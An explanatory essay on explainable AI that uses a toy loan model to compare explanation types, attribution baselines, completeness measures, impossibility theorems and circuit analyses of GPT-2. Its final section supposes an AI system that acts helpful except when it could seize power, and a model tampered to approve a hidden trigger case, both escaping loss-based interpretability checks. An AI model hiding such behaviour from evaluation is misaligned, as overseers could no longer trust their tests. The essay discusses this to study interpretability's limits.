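The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high and use interpretable models instead. One of her reasons, which Leblanc quotes, is that an explanation completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box, making the black box unnecessary. So as long as people need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.

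In the loan example, the formula matches the 500 trees on every decision, so a lender who offered it as an explanation could delete the trees and use the formula instead. A simpler explanation, such as "we approve anyone with at most one debt", has exceptions. For example, an applicant with an income of 2, one debt and no years in the job scores 4 − 3 + 0 = 1, and the trees reject the application.

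But Rudin assumes that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model, and many are not meant to. The statement about people with an income of 4 and three years in the job is always true of the trees, but a lender couldn't replace the trees with it because it covers only a few applicants. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) also holds that explanations need not capture a model's full behaviour and can offer glimpses of how it works.

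The argument is still a good one against surrogate models, which are simpler models fitted to imitate a complex one. Partial explanations also raise the practical worry that readers will apply them too broadly. An applicant with two debts who reads that one fewer would have been enough for approval may tell a friend that the lender approves anyone with one debt, which could be false for the friend.

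Leblanc accepts that explanations of black boxes are necessarily wrong, and proposes explaining interpretable models too, because this removes or reduces the problems with explanations. One benefit is that users can check the explanations. With a black box, Leblanc argues, they must either trust an explanation blindly or check it against other explanations that have the same problem. With the formula, an officer who reads that one fewer debt would have led to approval can confirm it by calculating 8 − 3 + 3 = 8.

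The complaint about blind trust seems too strong, however. Anyone who can run the 500 trees can test the claim about one debt fewer by entering the lower number. They can't easily test a claim about the inner workings, such as that debts played the largest part in the vote. Such claims can be wrong. Leblanc mentions that TreeSHAP, a popular tool that scores each feature's contribution to a tree model's output, can give a nonzero score to a feature with no influence on the prediction.

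*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oh, defends approximations. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models they know are false in places. Oh's standard for explanations is "bounded factivity", meaning truth within openly stated limits. An explanation should include the conditions under which it holds and lead to testable predictions. The rule about having at most one debt fails this standard if the lender offers it for everyone, but meets it if the lender adds the conditions on income and years in the job.

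Oh also compares explanations to maps. An interpretable model is a simplified picture of the world, and a post hoc explanation is a simplified picture of a model, so it would be odd to accept one simplification and reject the other. The argument works better for science than for lending. A scientist who uses a model to study a disease wants to learn about the disease, and can check ideas from the explanation against patients. Our applicant wants to know what the model did, because the model made the decision, but has nothing to check the explanation against.

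Oh limits the defence to supervised models for scientific use whose workings are open to inspection, and excludes explanation methods that do no better than random attribution. Oh cites Bilodeau and colleagues, who showed that many popular methods do no better than random, although carefully designed methods for specific tasks can be reliable. The defence therefore covers only good approximations, and researchers still have to identify them.

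In the loan example, Rudin's practical advice is right, because a simple formula makes the same decisions as the 500 trees. Where nobody has found such a formula, the choice is harder and depends on how much the explanations leave out and whether what they include is true.

### The model or the model with its tool

The case of the 500 trees depends on counting the tool as part of the system. Without the tool, the trees output only decisions. So it matters whether explainability is a property of the model alone or of the model together with its tool.

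Sources differ on whether explanations come from the model itself or can also come from a separate tool. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe explainability in terms of actions the model itself takes. For Mumuni and Mumuni, it is the ability of a model "or its surrogate" to describe what informs the decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues want the law to treat an AI system and its XAI tool as one unit. They worried that the EU's AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote, might treat the two separately, and they ask who is responsible when a provider attaches an unsuitable tool to a model that works properly.

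If only reasons the model itself gives counted towards explainability, the argument from the two loan models would need a different second case. A language model might be one, since it can write out reasons itself. But this restriction would make explainability depend on how engineers package their software. If they built the explanation tool into the same program as the 500 trees, the model would become explainable, even though the applicant would receive the same letter as before.

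It therefore seems better to attribute explainability to the model together with a named tool. Two lenders could then use the same 500-tree model and differ in explainability because one has a better tool. This makes sense because their applicants receive different reasons.

The drawback of this definition is that almost any model counts as explainable. Many explanation tools, including the one in the example, work without access to a model's internals, so anyone who can enter inputs and read the outputs can use them. If nobody can query the model freely, the lender could still use the program that prints "Refused because your score was too low". A lender who advertises an "explainable" model has therefore promised very little. It is more informative to ask what reasons the system gives and how much they cover.

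### Grading by type and completeness

One proposal is that explainability consists of the types of reasons a system can output and how complete those reasons are. To assess how explainable a lending system is, for example, one would identify the types of explanation it produces and how much of the relevant behaviour each type accounts for.

Suppose three lenders use the same 500 trees with different explanation tools. The first tool reports that our applicant would have been approved with one debt fewer. The second lists that change along with one more year in the job and an extra 5,000 of income, any one of which would have been enough. Both give counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have changed the decision, and the second is more complete because it lists more of these changes. The third tool reports that income contributed 8 points, debts −6 and years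 in the job 3. This is a feature attribution, a different type of explanation, so we would have to decide how to compare the two types before we could say whether it is more or less complete than the others.

This proposal seems to have no single author, but its parts appear in several places. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* quotes a view on which explainability covers both interpretability and completeness, meaning that the explanation is a close enough approximation for people to audit. This view includes the proposal's second part, completeness, but has interpretability in place of the type of reasons. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben to distinguish types of explanation by their completeness, meaning how much of an event's causal chain and necessity they can explain. The proposal treats type and completeness as separate, so two counterfactual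 explanations can differ in completeness and still be of the same type.

*A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* comes closest to quantifying how complete an explanation is. It suggests that an explanation based on some of a model's parameters might account for a portion of what happens between input and output, "say 70%". The figure is only an illustration, and defining what it is a percentage of would take a good deal of work.

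The proposal lets examiners inspect a system's explanations without first recruiting people to read them, by listing the types of explanation the system outputs and checking what each covers. Examiners would still need a separate test of whether applicants understand the letters.

The proposal has a gap because type and completeness do not guarantee truth. A tool could invent a contribution for every feature, make the contributions add up to the score, and appear to give a complete feature attribution. Either completeness has to count only what is true of the model, or examiners have to check faithfulness separately. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of XAI in human decision-making, reports a definition that includes truth, under which an explanation is complete when it accurately describes the mechanics of the system.

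## What makes two explanations the same type

Anyone who grades a lending system by the types of explanation it outputs needs a way to tell when two explanations are the same type. Names such as "feature attribution" and "counterfactual" help, but explanations with the same name can be answers to different questions.

### Four explanations of one refusal

A feature attribution measures each feature's contribution against a reference case, called the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the lender's average applicant, who has an income of 5 (50,000), one debt and four years in the job, and so scores 10 − 3 + 4 = 11. Our applicant scored 5, a difference of −6. Income contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, debts contribute −3 × (2 − 1) = −3, and years in the job contribute 1 × (3 − 4) = −1.

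A counterfactual explanation is that one more year in the job would have brought approval, because 8 − 6 + 4 = 6.

The lender could also state the rule that it refuses everyone with an income of at most 4, at least two debts and at most three years in the job. Nobody in that group can score more than our applicant's 5, so the rule has no exceptions.

Finally, the lender could point to an example, such as a similar person it also refused. Someone with an income of 3.5, two debts and four years in the job scores 7 − 6 + 4 = 5.

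The attribution ranks years in the job last, yet one more year reverses the decision. The two letters are consistent because they explain different things. The attribution explains why our applicant scored 6 points below the average applicant, and years in the job contributed least to that gap. The counterfactual shows how the applicant could have gained the one missing point. Matching the average applicant on any one feature would have been enough.

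People do confuse these questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists several misreadings that have appeared in published papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution. For our applicant, that would mean another 10,000 of income lowers the score by 2, when it actually raises it by 2.

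Whether an attribution explains the score or the decision also matters. The 500 trees never compute a score, so a tool for them must either use the score of a model that imitates them or explain the decision, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A popular method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. It changes the average applicant's features into our applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each change. In all six orders, the decision remains an approval until the last feature changes. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets −1/3, and years in the job now ties with debts.

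Simpler methods give different numbers. If we start from the average applicant and change only one feature to our applicant's value, the lender still approves, so each feature gets 0. If we start from our applicant and change only one feature to the average, the lender always approves, so each feature's actual value seems to have caused the whole denial and gets −1. All these calculations are correct and use the average applicant as the baseline.

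### How researchers sort explanations

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations without human participants. They distinguish five types:

- feature attributions
- concept explanations, which use higher-level ideas that people can recognise, such as a visual pattern
- example explanations, which use particular cases
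- white-box surrogates, which are readable surrogate models that cover either all inputs or only some
- natural language explanations

Under this scheme, our four explanations fall into three types. The rule is a white-box surrogate, and the counterfactual and the similar applicant are both example explanations. A letter that only puts the attribution into words is not a natural language explanation, because the wording adds no content.

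Dembinsky and colleagues group the counterfactual with the similar applicant because they sort explanations by what a metric can take as input. The counterfactual is a person with an income of 4, two debts and four years in the job, whom the lender would approve. The similar applicant is a person with an income of 3.5 and the same debts and years, whom the lender refused. These cases answer different questions, but they have the same form, so a program that measures how far a case is from our applicant can handle both. Dembinsky and colleagues also say that their categories are not mutually exclusive.

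*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations by how people should evaluate them. *Diagnostic* explanations identify what in the model produced a particular output, and *Expectation* explanations describe the model's general regularities. *Explication* explanations make an output understandable to a person, and *Role* explanations justify using the model in its social setting. Yao counts Shapley values as Diagnostic and a tool that presents feature relevance in "what if" terms as Explication, so our attribution and counterfactual are probably different types. None of our four explanations is a Role explanation, because none justifies letting a lender decide by formula.

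Yao's view is a form of explanatory pluralism, which holds that there are several types of explanation, each suited to a different need, and that none takes priority. For example, if someone wrote a wrong prescription, learning that the writer is a doctor tells us whether they were entitled to write it, but not whether they misjudged the case or used a faulty instrument. Pluralism seems right about the refused loan too. The applicant who wants to reapply and the examiner who suspects that the lender penalises debts too heavily need different answers, and improving one answer will not turn it into the other.

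Yao's categories are less useful for deciding whether two particular explanations are the same type. An engineer who checks the sentence about one more year by running the model treats it as Diagnostic, while an applicant who needs to understand it would judge it as Explication. But Yao connects the two kinds by requiring that what people tell an applicant also match the mechanism that produced the output.

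Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, classifies explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. The candidates for both are the parts of machine learning: the system in the world, the dataset, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, and the training procedure. (Räz calls the results "interpretability types", but here they would be types of explanation.)

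This distinction is useful for our two lenders, which have the same function but different models. Anyone can establish the counterfactual, the rule and the similar applicant's refusal by entering inputs and reading decisions, so all three are equally true of both lenders. The statement that each debt takes three points off the score draws on the model itself and is true only of the formula. An explanation that drew on the old loans in the training records would be another type.

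Räz adds that explanations of the same type can still differ in their contrast, meaning what the questioner wants the outcome compared with. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than other food. Similarly, an applicant may ask why the lender refused them, why it refused rather than approved them, or which similar applicants it would have approved. The counterfactual answers only the last question.

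Miller holds that all explanations are contrastive. Räz disagrees, partly because a contrast can exclude what most needs explaining. If a rejected loan applicant asks which small change would have brought approval, the answer leaves the lender's formula unexplained. The applicant might do better to ask why the lender uses that formula.

### One method in several categories

Many other classification schemes exist. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, chosen as representative rather than by a systematic search. Some sort methods by how they work and some by what they produce. Others use several independent dimensions, such as whether an explanation covers one prediction or the whole model, and the rest mix these approaches.

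As a result, the papers can put the same method in different categories. One classifies counterfactuals as local explanations, which explain single predictions, and another classifies them as example-based. LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple model around one input and reads off a weight for each feature, appears under surrogate models, "explanation by simplification" and feature importance.

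Much of this disagreement is only apparent. A counterfactual can be both "local", which describes how much it covers, and "example-based", which describes what it looks like. "Explanation by simplification" is mostly another name for using a surrogate. Other cases are harder to reconcile. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both produce feature attributions for neural networks, but one paper classifies only DeepLIFT as perturbation-based (changing the inputs and observing the output), while another classifies only Integrated Gradients that way.

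Speith proposes recording each property of a method separately, including its scope, how it works, its result and its output format, and allowing more than one entry per property where necessary. LIME could then be listed as producing both a surrogate model and feature importances.

Some of these properties don't affect whether two explanations are the same type. An analyst could find the loan attributions −2, −3 and −1 by reading the coefficients, or by entering applicants and recording how their scores change. Both methods give the same explanation. Similarly, if the lender replaces a bar chart of the three numbers with a sentence containing them, the applicant receives the same explanation. Output format still matters to readers, as Speith points out, because numbers may not suit laypeople and text takes time to read.

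### Changing the baseline

Feature attributions pose a further problem because the lender can change the baseline without changing anything else. Suppose the lender compares our applicant with someone who has an income of 4, one debt and one year in the job. That person scores 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, which is exactly on the approval line. Income now contributes 0, debts −3 and years in the job +2. The table also includes another baseline on the approval line and one of all zeros.

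| Baseline (income, debts, years) | Baseline score | Income | Debts | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (5, 1, 4) | 11 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| On the approval line (4, 1, 1) | 6 | 0 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Also on the line (4, 2, 4) | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0 | +8 | −6 | +3 | +5 |

The applicant, the model and the method are the same in every row. Integrated Gradients would give these numbers too. It follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

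attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

For the loan score, this sensitivity is the coefficient, so each attribution is the coefficient times the difference from the baseline. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) concludes from this property that changing the baseline "changes the question being answered". If the baseline is the average applicant, the question is why our applicant scored 6 points below average, but if it is an applicant who was just barely approved, the question is why ours scored 1 point less than that applicant.

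Income gets 0 in the second row because our applicant has the same income as the baseline, although an extra 5,000 would have got them approved. *GANMEX* (2020) describes this as a general problem with fixed baselines, which can hide the importance of features whose values are close to the baseline's. The contribution of years in the job changes from −1 to +2 because our applicant has one year less than the average applicant but two years more than the applicant on the line. In both cases, another year would add a point.

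These changes also occur outside toy models. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a baseline of zeros and a baseline of average values gave opposite signs for most features, with the same model and input, as happens for income and years in the table. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) found that baselines can significantly alter the discriminative power of attributions on tabular data, the kind that lenders use.

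Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that the right baseline is neutral for the model, and so must lie on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither outcome. This is appealing for the refused loan applicant, who missed the boundary by one point and may not care about the average applicant. With the baseline in the third row, the whole shortfall is due to years in the job, which is the same information that the counterfactual gave. But many possible applicants lie on the boundary, so Morasso and colleagues also need a criterion for choosing one boundary point for each input. They tested their method only on synthetic data.

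Zero is the traditional baseline, and the last row shows that the three terms of the applicant's sum are an attribution with that baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that using an ordinary input value to stand for a missing feature is ambiguous. For instance, zero debts could mean that the lender knows nothing about the applicant's debts, or that the applicant has none, which is in their favor.

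Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution *should* change with the baseline, and that this is a fault only if researchers omit their baseline or present their result as the only correct one. That seems right. The first two rows are both called feature attributions, but they answer different questions, so they are not the same type in the sense that a comparison requires. It would make no sense to say one tool did better than another because it gave years in the job +2 instead of −1.

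### What has to match

Before comparing two explanations, one has to fix the question, the form, the scope and the baseline.

The question includes which output needs explaining and what counts as an answer. The decision attributions of 0, −1/3 and −1 had the same form and baseline, but came from different questions about what would happen if a feature changed. Leblanc mentions that permutation feature importance and leave-one-covariate-out, two methods meant to measure how important a feature is, gave notably different results even for a simple linear model. The first shuffles a feature's values and keeps the model, while the second retrains the model without the feature. If the lender retrained without years in the job, the new model might rely more on income, because the two tend to rise together. Shuffling the years would leave the model's use of income unchanged.

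Form means the kind of content in the answer, such as a number for each feature, a changed input, a condition or a case. The form is the same whether the lender prints the answer as text or as a chart, although researchers who test explanations on people would have to keep the presentation constant too.

Scope is the set of outputs an explanation covers. Dembinsky and colleagues don't use it to separate types, because most metrics for single predictions can be adapted to a whole model, and vice versa. But sharing a metric doesn't make the explanations interchangeable. Suppose a lender reports that debts matter most across all its applicants. A refused applicant with an income of 1, one debt and four years in the job scores 2 − 3 + 4 = 3, and income accounts for the entire gap of −8 from the average applicant's score. The lender's report could be true without helping to explain this refusal.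 The rule covers a group of applicants, so its scope lies between these two.

Strictly speaking, only attributions have a baseline, but other explanations depend on similar choices. To find the *nearest* applicant whom the lender would approve, somebody has to decide whether one more year in the job is a smaller change than an extra 5,000 of income, and which changes are allowed. Morasso and colleagues describe earlier work on rejected loans that could hold the customer's age fixed, so that the counterfactual had to change other features, such as salary. For an explanation by example, somebody has to decide what makes two applicants similar.

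One objection is that such strict matching creates far too many types. There are endless possible baselines, and a lender could avoid comparison with its competitors by choosing an unusual one. Räz hopes that people can settle on a limited set of reasonable questions and acceptable answers to each, but says nobody has identified these sets yet. Broad names are still useful for finding methods, but two results with the same name shouldn't be expected to agree on that basis alone.

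Sarpong and Commey cite a study that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and other mathematical assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They recommend that researchers first check that both methods explain the same output, then compare their assumptions and baselines, and then measure any approximation error before reporting that the methods really disagree.

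This is easy to check with the loan score. If two tools explain our applicant's score against the average applicant, and one assigns −1 to years in the job while the other assigns −4, the second tool is wrong. A tool that reports only the −3 for debts is not wrong, but it explains only half of the gap.

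## What it means for an explanation to be complete

An explanation is complete to the degree that it accounts for the behaviour it is meant to explain. If our applicant scored 6 points below the average applicant, a lender who says only that debts took off 3 points has explained half the gap. Researchers also use "complete" in several other senses, and an explanation can be complete in one sense and very incomplete in another.

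### Different senses of the word

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) calls an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The sentence "one more year in the job would have brought approval" lets readers anticipate the decision on one other applicant, while the loan formula lets them anticipate the decision on every applicant. The paper adds that revealing all of a computer program's operations and parameters is a perfectly complete explanation of it. A printout of the 500 trees would therefore be perfectly complete, even if nobody could use it.

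*Explaining Explanations in AI*, a different paper with a similar title, follows Ruben in judging completeness by how much of the causal chain an explanation gives. It contrasts full scientific explanations with ordinary ones, which give only some of the causes. The causes of our applicant's refusal extend beyond the formula. The coefficient of −3 came from how earlier borrowers repaid, which depended on their wages, their health and the economy. *How people detect incomplete explanations*, a psychological study, points out that in theory people can always elaborate a causal explanation further. Completeness in this sense therefore has no point that counts as 100% unless somebody decides where the chain should start.

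Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, define completeness ("the whole truth") as the extent to which an explanation describes all of the underlying system, and soundness ("nothing but the truth") as the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of the system. A letter that mentions only the 3 points for debts is sound but incomplete. A language model's written reasoning may similarly leave out something that influenced its answer. A letter that attributes −4 to debts, −1 to income and −1 to years in the job covers the whole gap, but two of its three numbers are wrong.

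Completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' sense includes some soundness, because a false account doesn't help anyone anticipate what a system will do. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) renames it fidelity and splits it into completeness and soundness, as Kulesza and colleagues do. Under the paper's strict definition, a complete explanation must contain enough information to compute the output for a given input. The formula meets this standard, but the sentence about one more year doesn't.

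It seems best to test soundness separately from completeness, because a lender could not tell from a single score whether a letter was incomplete and needed additions or was unsound and needed corrections.

### Scoring the loan explanations

Our applicant has 5 points and the average applicant has 11. Debts account for 3 points of the difference, income for 2 and years in the job for 1. Suppose also that the lender refused 100 people last month, and 40 of them met the conditions of its rule (an income of at most 4, at least two debts and at most three years in the job).

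| Explanation | What it covers | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 3 of the 6 points | 50% |
| Debts and income | 5 of the 6 points | 83% |
| Debts, income and years in the job | 6 of the 6 points | 100% |
| The rule | 40 of the 100 refused applicants | 40% |

The 50% is a share of one applicant's score and the 40% is a share of cases, so comparing them doesn't show that naming debts is more complete than stating the rule. The rule fully accounts for our applicant's refusal, which is one of the 40 it covers, but it doesn't explain any of the other 60.

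The share of the score explained also depends on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares our applicant with the borderline applicant who has an income of 4, one debt and one year in the job. Debts then contribute −3 and years in the job +2, for a total gap of −1. By the same calculation, naming debts alone explains 3 points of a 1-point gap, or 300%. The lender could avoid this by ignoring the signs, which gives 3 out of 5, or 60%, but that is a share of the contributions' absolute values added together, not of the gap. With the other borderline applicant as the baseline, debts contribute nothing, so naming them explains 0% of the gap. If the lender explains the decision instead of the score, the Shapley calculation gives each feature one third of the credit, so naming debts explains 33%.

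The share of cases that the rule covers depends on which cases we count. If the lender also approved 100 people last month, the rule covers 40 of 200 decisions, or 20%. The lender could raise the rule's coverage by dropping the condition on income, but the rule would then be false for some people. For example, someone with an income of 6, two debts and three years in the job scores 12 − 6 + 3 = 9, and the lender approves them. The lender could instead add more rules, but that would make the explanation longer. *Explaining Explanations in AI* describes this as a trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how many cases it covers and how accurate it is.

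### More complete and harder to read

Gilpin and colleagues argue that it is difficult to make an explanation both complete and easy to understand. They call ease of understanding "interpretability", but they mean it as a property of the explanation. The most accurate explanations are hard for people to follow, and the easiest ones often don't help people predict anything.

"Explaining Explanations" recommends judging a method by its whole curve, from the explanations that are easiest to understand to the most complete ones. For our applicant, an attribution that lists the largest contributions first reaches 50% completeness with one feature, 83% with two and 100% with three. In a model with thousands of features, the curve might rise much more slowly, and a lender whose letter gave only the top feature would hide that slower rise.

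Gilpin and colleagues' reason is partly ethical, as they consider it wrong to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations. They cite Herman's warning that people who rate explanations are strongly biased towards simple ones, so researchers who rely on these ratings may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. A system that offers more detail on request at least lets users find out what the short version left out.

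The trade-off may be weaker than it sounds. Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper, and measured how well they understood the recommender. They varied soundness by describing the 100 decision trees that chose the songs, a single tree that imitated them, or a tree with only one question. They varied completeness by adding kinds of information, such as an overview of the whole process. The group with the most sound and most complete explanations had three of the top four scores for understanding. Most people who received moderate explanations scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected those explanations to work best.

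People seemed to better understand how the system chose artists when explanations were more complete, but understood it less well when explanations were more sound, perhaps because they focused on the complicated trees. But people given complete, unsound explanations trusted them least. With four or five people in each group, these results are only suggestive.

How an explanation presents its details may also matter. In the user study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who received a detailed explanation all at once did not consistently critique the system better than people who received a summary. Those who could open the details step by step took in much more of the content and reported a mental load similar to that of the summary groups.

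Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that an explanation need not be complete when its purpose is to judge whether a decision was justified. People accept explanations of official decisions that cite beliefs and aims, such as a judge's belief that an offender was remorseful, without asking how the judge's neurons produced the decision. Zerilli argues that a similar explanation of an automated decision is often enough, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. This is plausible for an applicant who wants to appeal, but less so for an examiner looking for a rare fault, because a short explanation that tracks the system's usual behaviour could easily omit the fault.

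### Attributions that add up

In work on feature attribution, "completeness" usually means that the attributions are additive, summing to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input x and its output for the baseline x′.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients and proved that it satisfies additivity. They call this property a sanity check that a method is reasonably comprehensive in its accounting, and consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium.

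*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives a version of completeness with many baselines, in which the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. This doesn't change the total for the loan score, because the average of the applicants' scores equals the score of the average applicant. It does change the total for the decision. The average applicant is approved, which counts as 1, but if the lender approves 60% of all applicants, the average decision is 0.6. The attributions for a refusal must then sum to −0.6 instead of −1.

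Any additive method explains 100% of the gap by construction, so additivity cannot show which of two such methods is better. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the model outputs the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients moves both numbers along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The first number is always the smaller along that line, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley method changes one number at a time, and the output stays at 0 until both have changed, so each gets ½. Both methods' attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one seems somewhat subjective.

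Additivity also can't replace a test of faithfulness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes another attribution method, lists additivity among the desirable axioms but also evaluates its attributions with separate faithfulness metrics.

### What an additive attribution can fail to tell people

Someone who reads that years in the job contributed −1 might conclude that staying longer would raise the score. This is correct for the loan formula, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for richer models such conclusions may be no more reliable than random guessing.

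The theorem applies to attribution methods that are additive and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, have both properties. In the theorem's setting, a user sees the attributions for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model responds to a small change in one feature, for instance that the score rises or that it falls.

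The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

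Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over the possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit. A test that was right 90% of the time under both hypotheses would exceed it, because 0.9 is greater than 1 − 0.9.

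A variation on the loan example shows why. Suppose two lenders each add a separate term for years in the job, worth 3 points at three years and 4 points at four. Between three and four years, one lender's term rises steadily, while the other's falls to 2.75 over the first three months and then climbs to 4. Against an average applicant with four years in the job, any additive and linear method must give our applicant's three years an attribution of 3 − 4 = −1 in both cases. Yet waiting three months would raise the first score by a quarter of a point and lower the second by the same amount. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rich enough class of models contains such a pair for every attribution and every two behaviours a user might want to tell apart.

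The theorem concerns worst cases, so it does not imply that SHAP always fails. It also exempts linear models like the loan formula, for which most methods identify the behaviour correctly. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions revealed which way to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

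An alternative is to query the model repeatedly. An applicant who wants to know whether three more months would help could ask the lender to enter the new value and read the result. This can take many queries. In one example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, takes roughly 20,000.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is mistaken in describing this theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. The preprint itself uses "complete" in yet another sense, for a ranking that puts all the features in order without ties. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that when features are strongly correlated, no such ranking can also be faithful to each model and stable when the lender retrains it. For example, a different random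 seed could change the top reason for a refusal from income to debt-to-income ratio. A lender who reported the two as tied would give up completeness in this sense, but would probably mislead fewer people.

### Complete circuits

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks ask whether an explanation includes every part of the network that contributes to a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a well-known early example, examines GPT-2 small, an old and small language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". The paper explains this with a circuit, a subset of the network's components that together perform a task. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

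"Interpretability in the Wild" tests a circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The paper calls a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains all the components the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. A faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism, because faithfulness in this sense concerns only performance.

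Some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, and others start doing so only when researchers disable the usual ones. A circuit without these backup heads could still produce the right name. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers detect such omissions by disabling random components of the circuit, disabling the same components in the whole model, and comparing how the two behave. If the circuit is complete, their behaviour should remain similar.

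To apply this test to the 500 trees, suppose 400 of them vote to refuse our applicant. An explanation that lists only 251 of those votes and counts the other 149 as approvals still gives the right decision. But if two of the listed trees changed their votes, the explanation would predict an approval by 251 to 249, while the real model would still refuse by 398 to 102.

Wang and colleagues' circuit did much better than a simple but faithful alternative, but still failed the most demanding tests. A circuit may also be incomplete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, if it works only on the kind of sentence it was found on. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 with automatically found circuits, each limited to 5% of the model's connections. On the usual scale, 1 means the circuit matches the whole model and 0 means it recovers none of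 the performance. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on that kind of sentence and −0.62 on sentences with three. Another, found on a variant labelled "letter", scored 0.40 on that variant and 0.42 on the sentences with two people. The first circuit barely worked even on its own kind of sentence, so its failure elsewhere is weak evidence about how far a good circuit would generalise.

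### The share of loss explained

Loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, averaged over a set of test inputs. Researchers often score an explanation of part of a network by how much of the performance it recovers:

share of loss explained = (L_removed − L_explanation) / (L_removed − L_model)

Here L_model is the normal loss, L_removed is the loss without the part being explained, and L_explanation is the loss when the researchers replace that part with what their explanation says it does. If these are 2, 6 and 3, the explanation recovers (6 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing the part.

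Some researchers in AI safety object that this score can be perfect while the explanation misses what matters most. Suppose an AI system behaves as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize power. On ordinary test inputs, the explanation "it behaves as a helpful assistant" accounts for 100% of the loss. A lending model could have the same problem. If someone tampered with the 500 trees to approve anyone with exactly nine debts, and no test applicant had nine debts, the formula would still appear to explain the model fully.

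Others reply that the share of loss recovered is a good way to track progress, because nobody could recover nearly all of a large language model's loss with an explanation that people understand unless they had learned a great deal about the model. They also expect a deceptive system to reason about its deception on many inputs, so an explanation of 99.9% of the loss would probably have to include that reasoning. They make an exception for tasks that people already know how to program. Anyone can write a procedure that performs well on these tasks without knowing how the network does them, so researchers also have to check that the procedure's steps match the network's.

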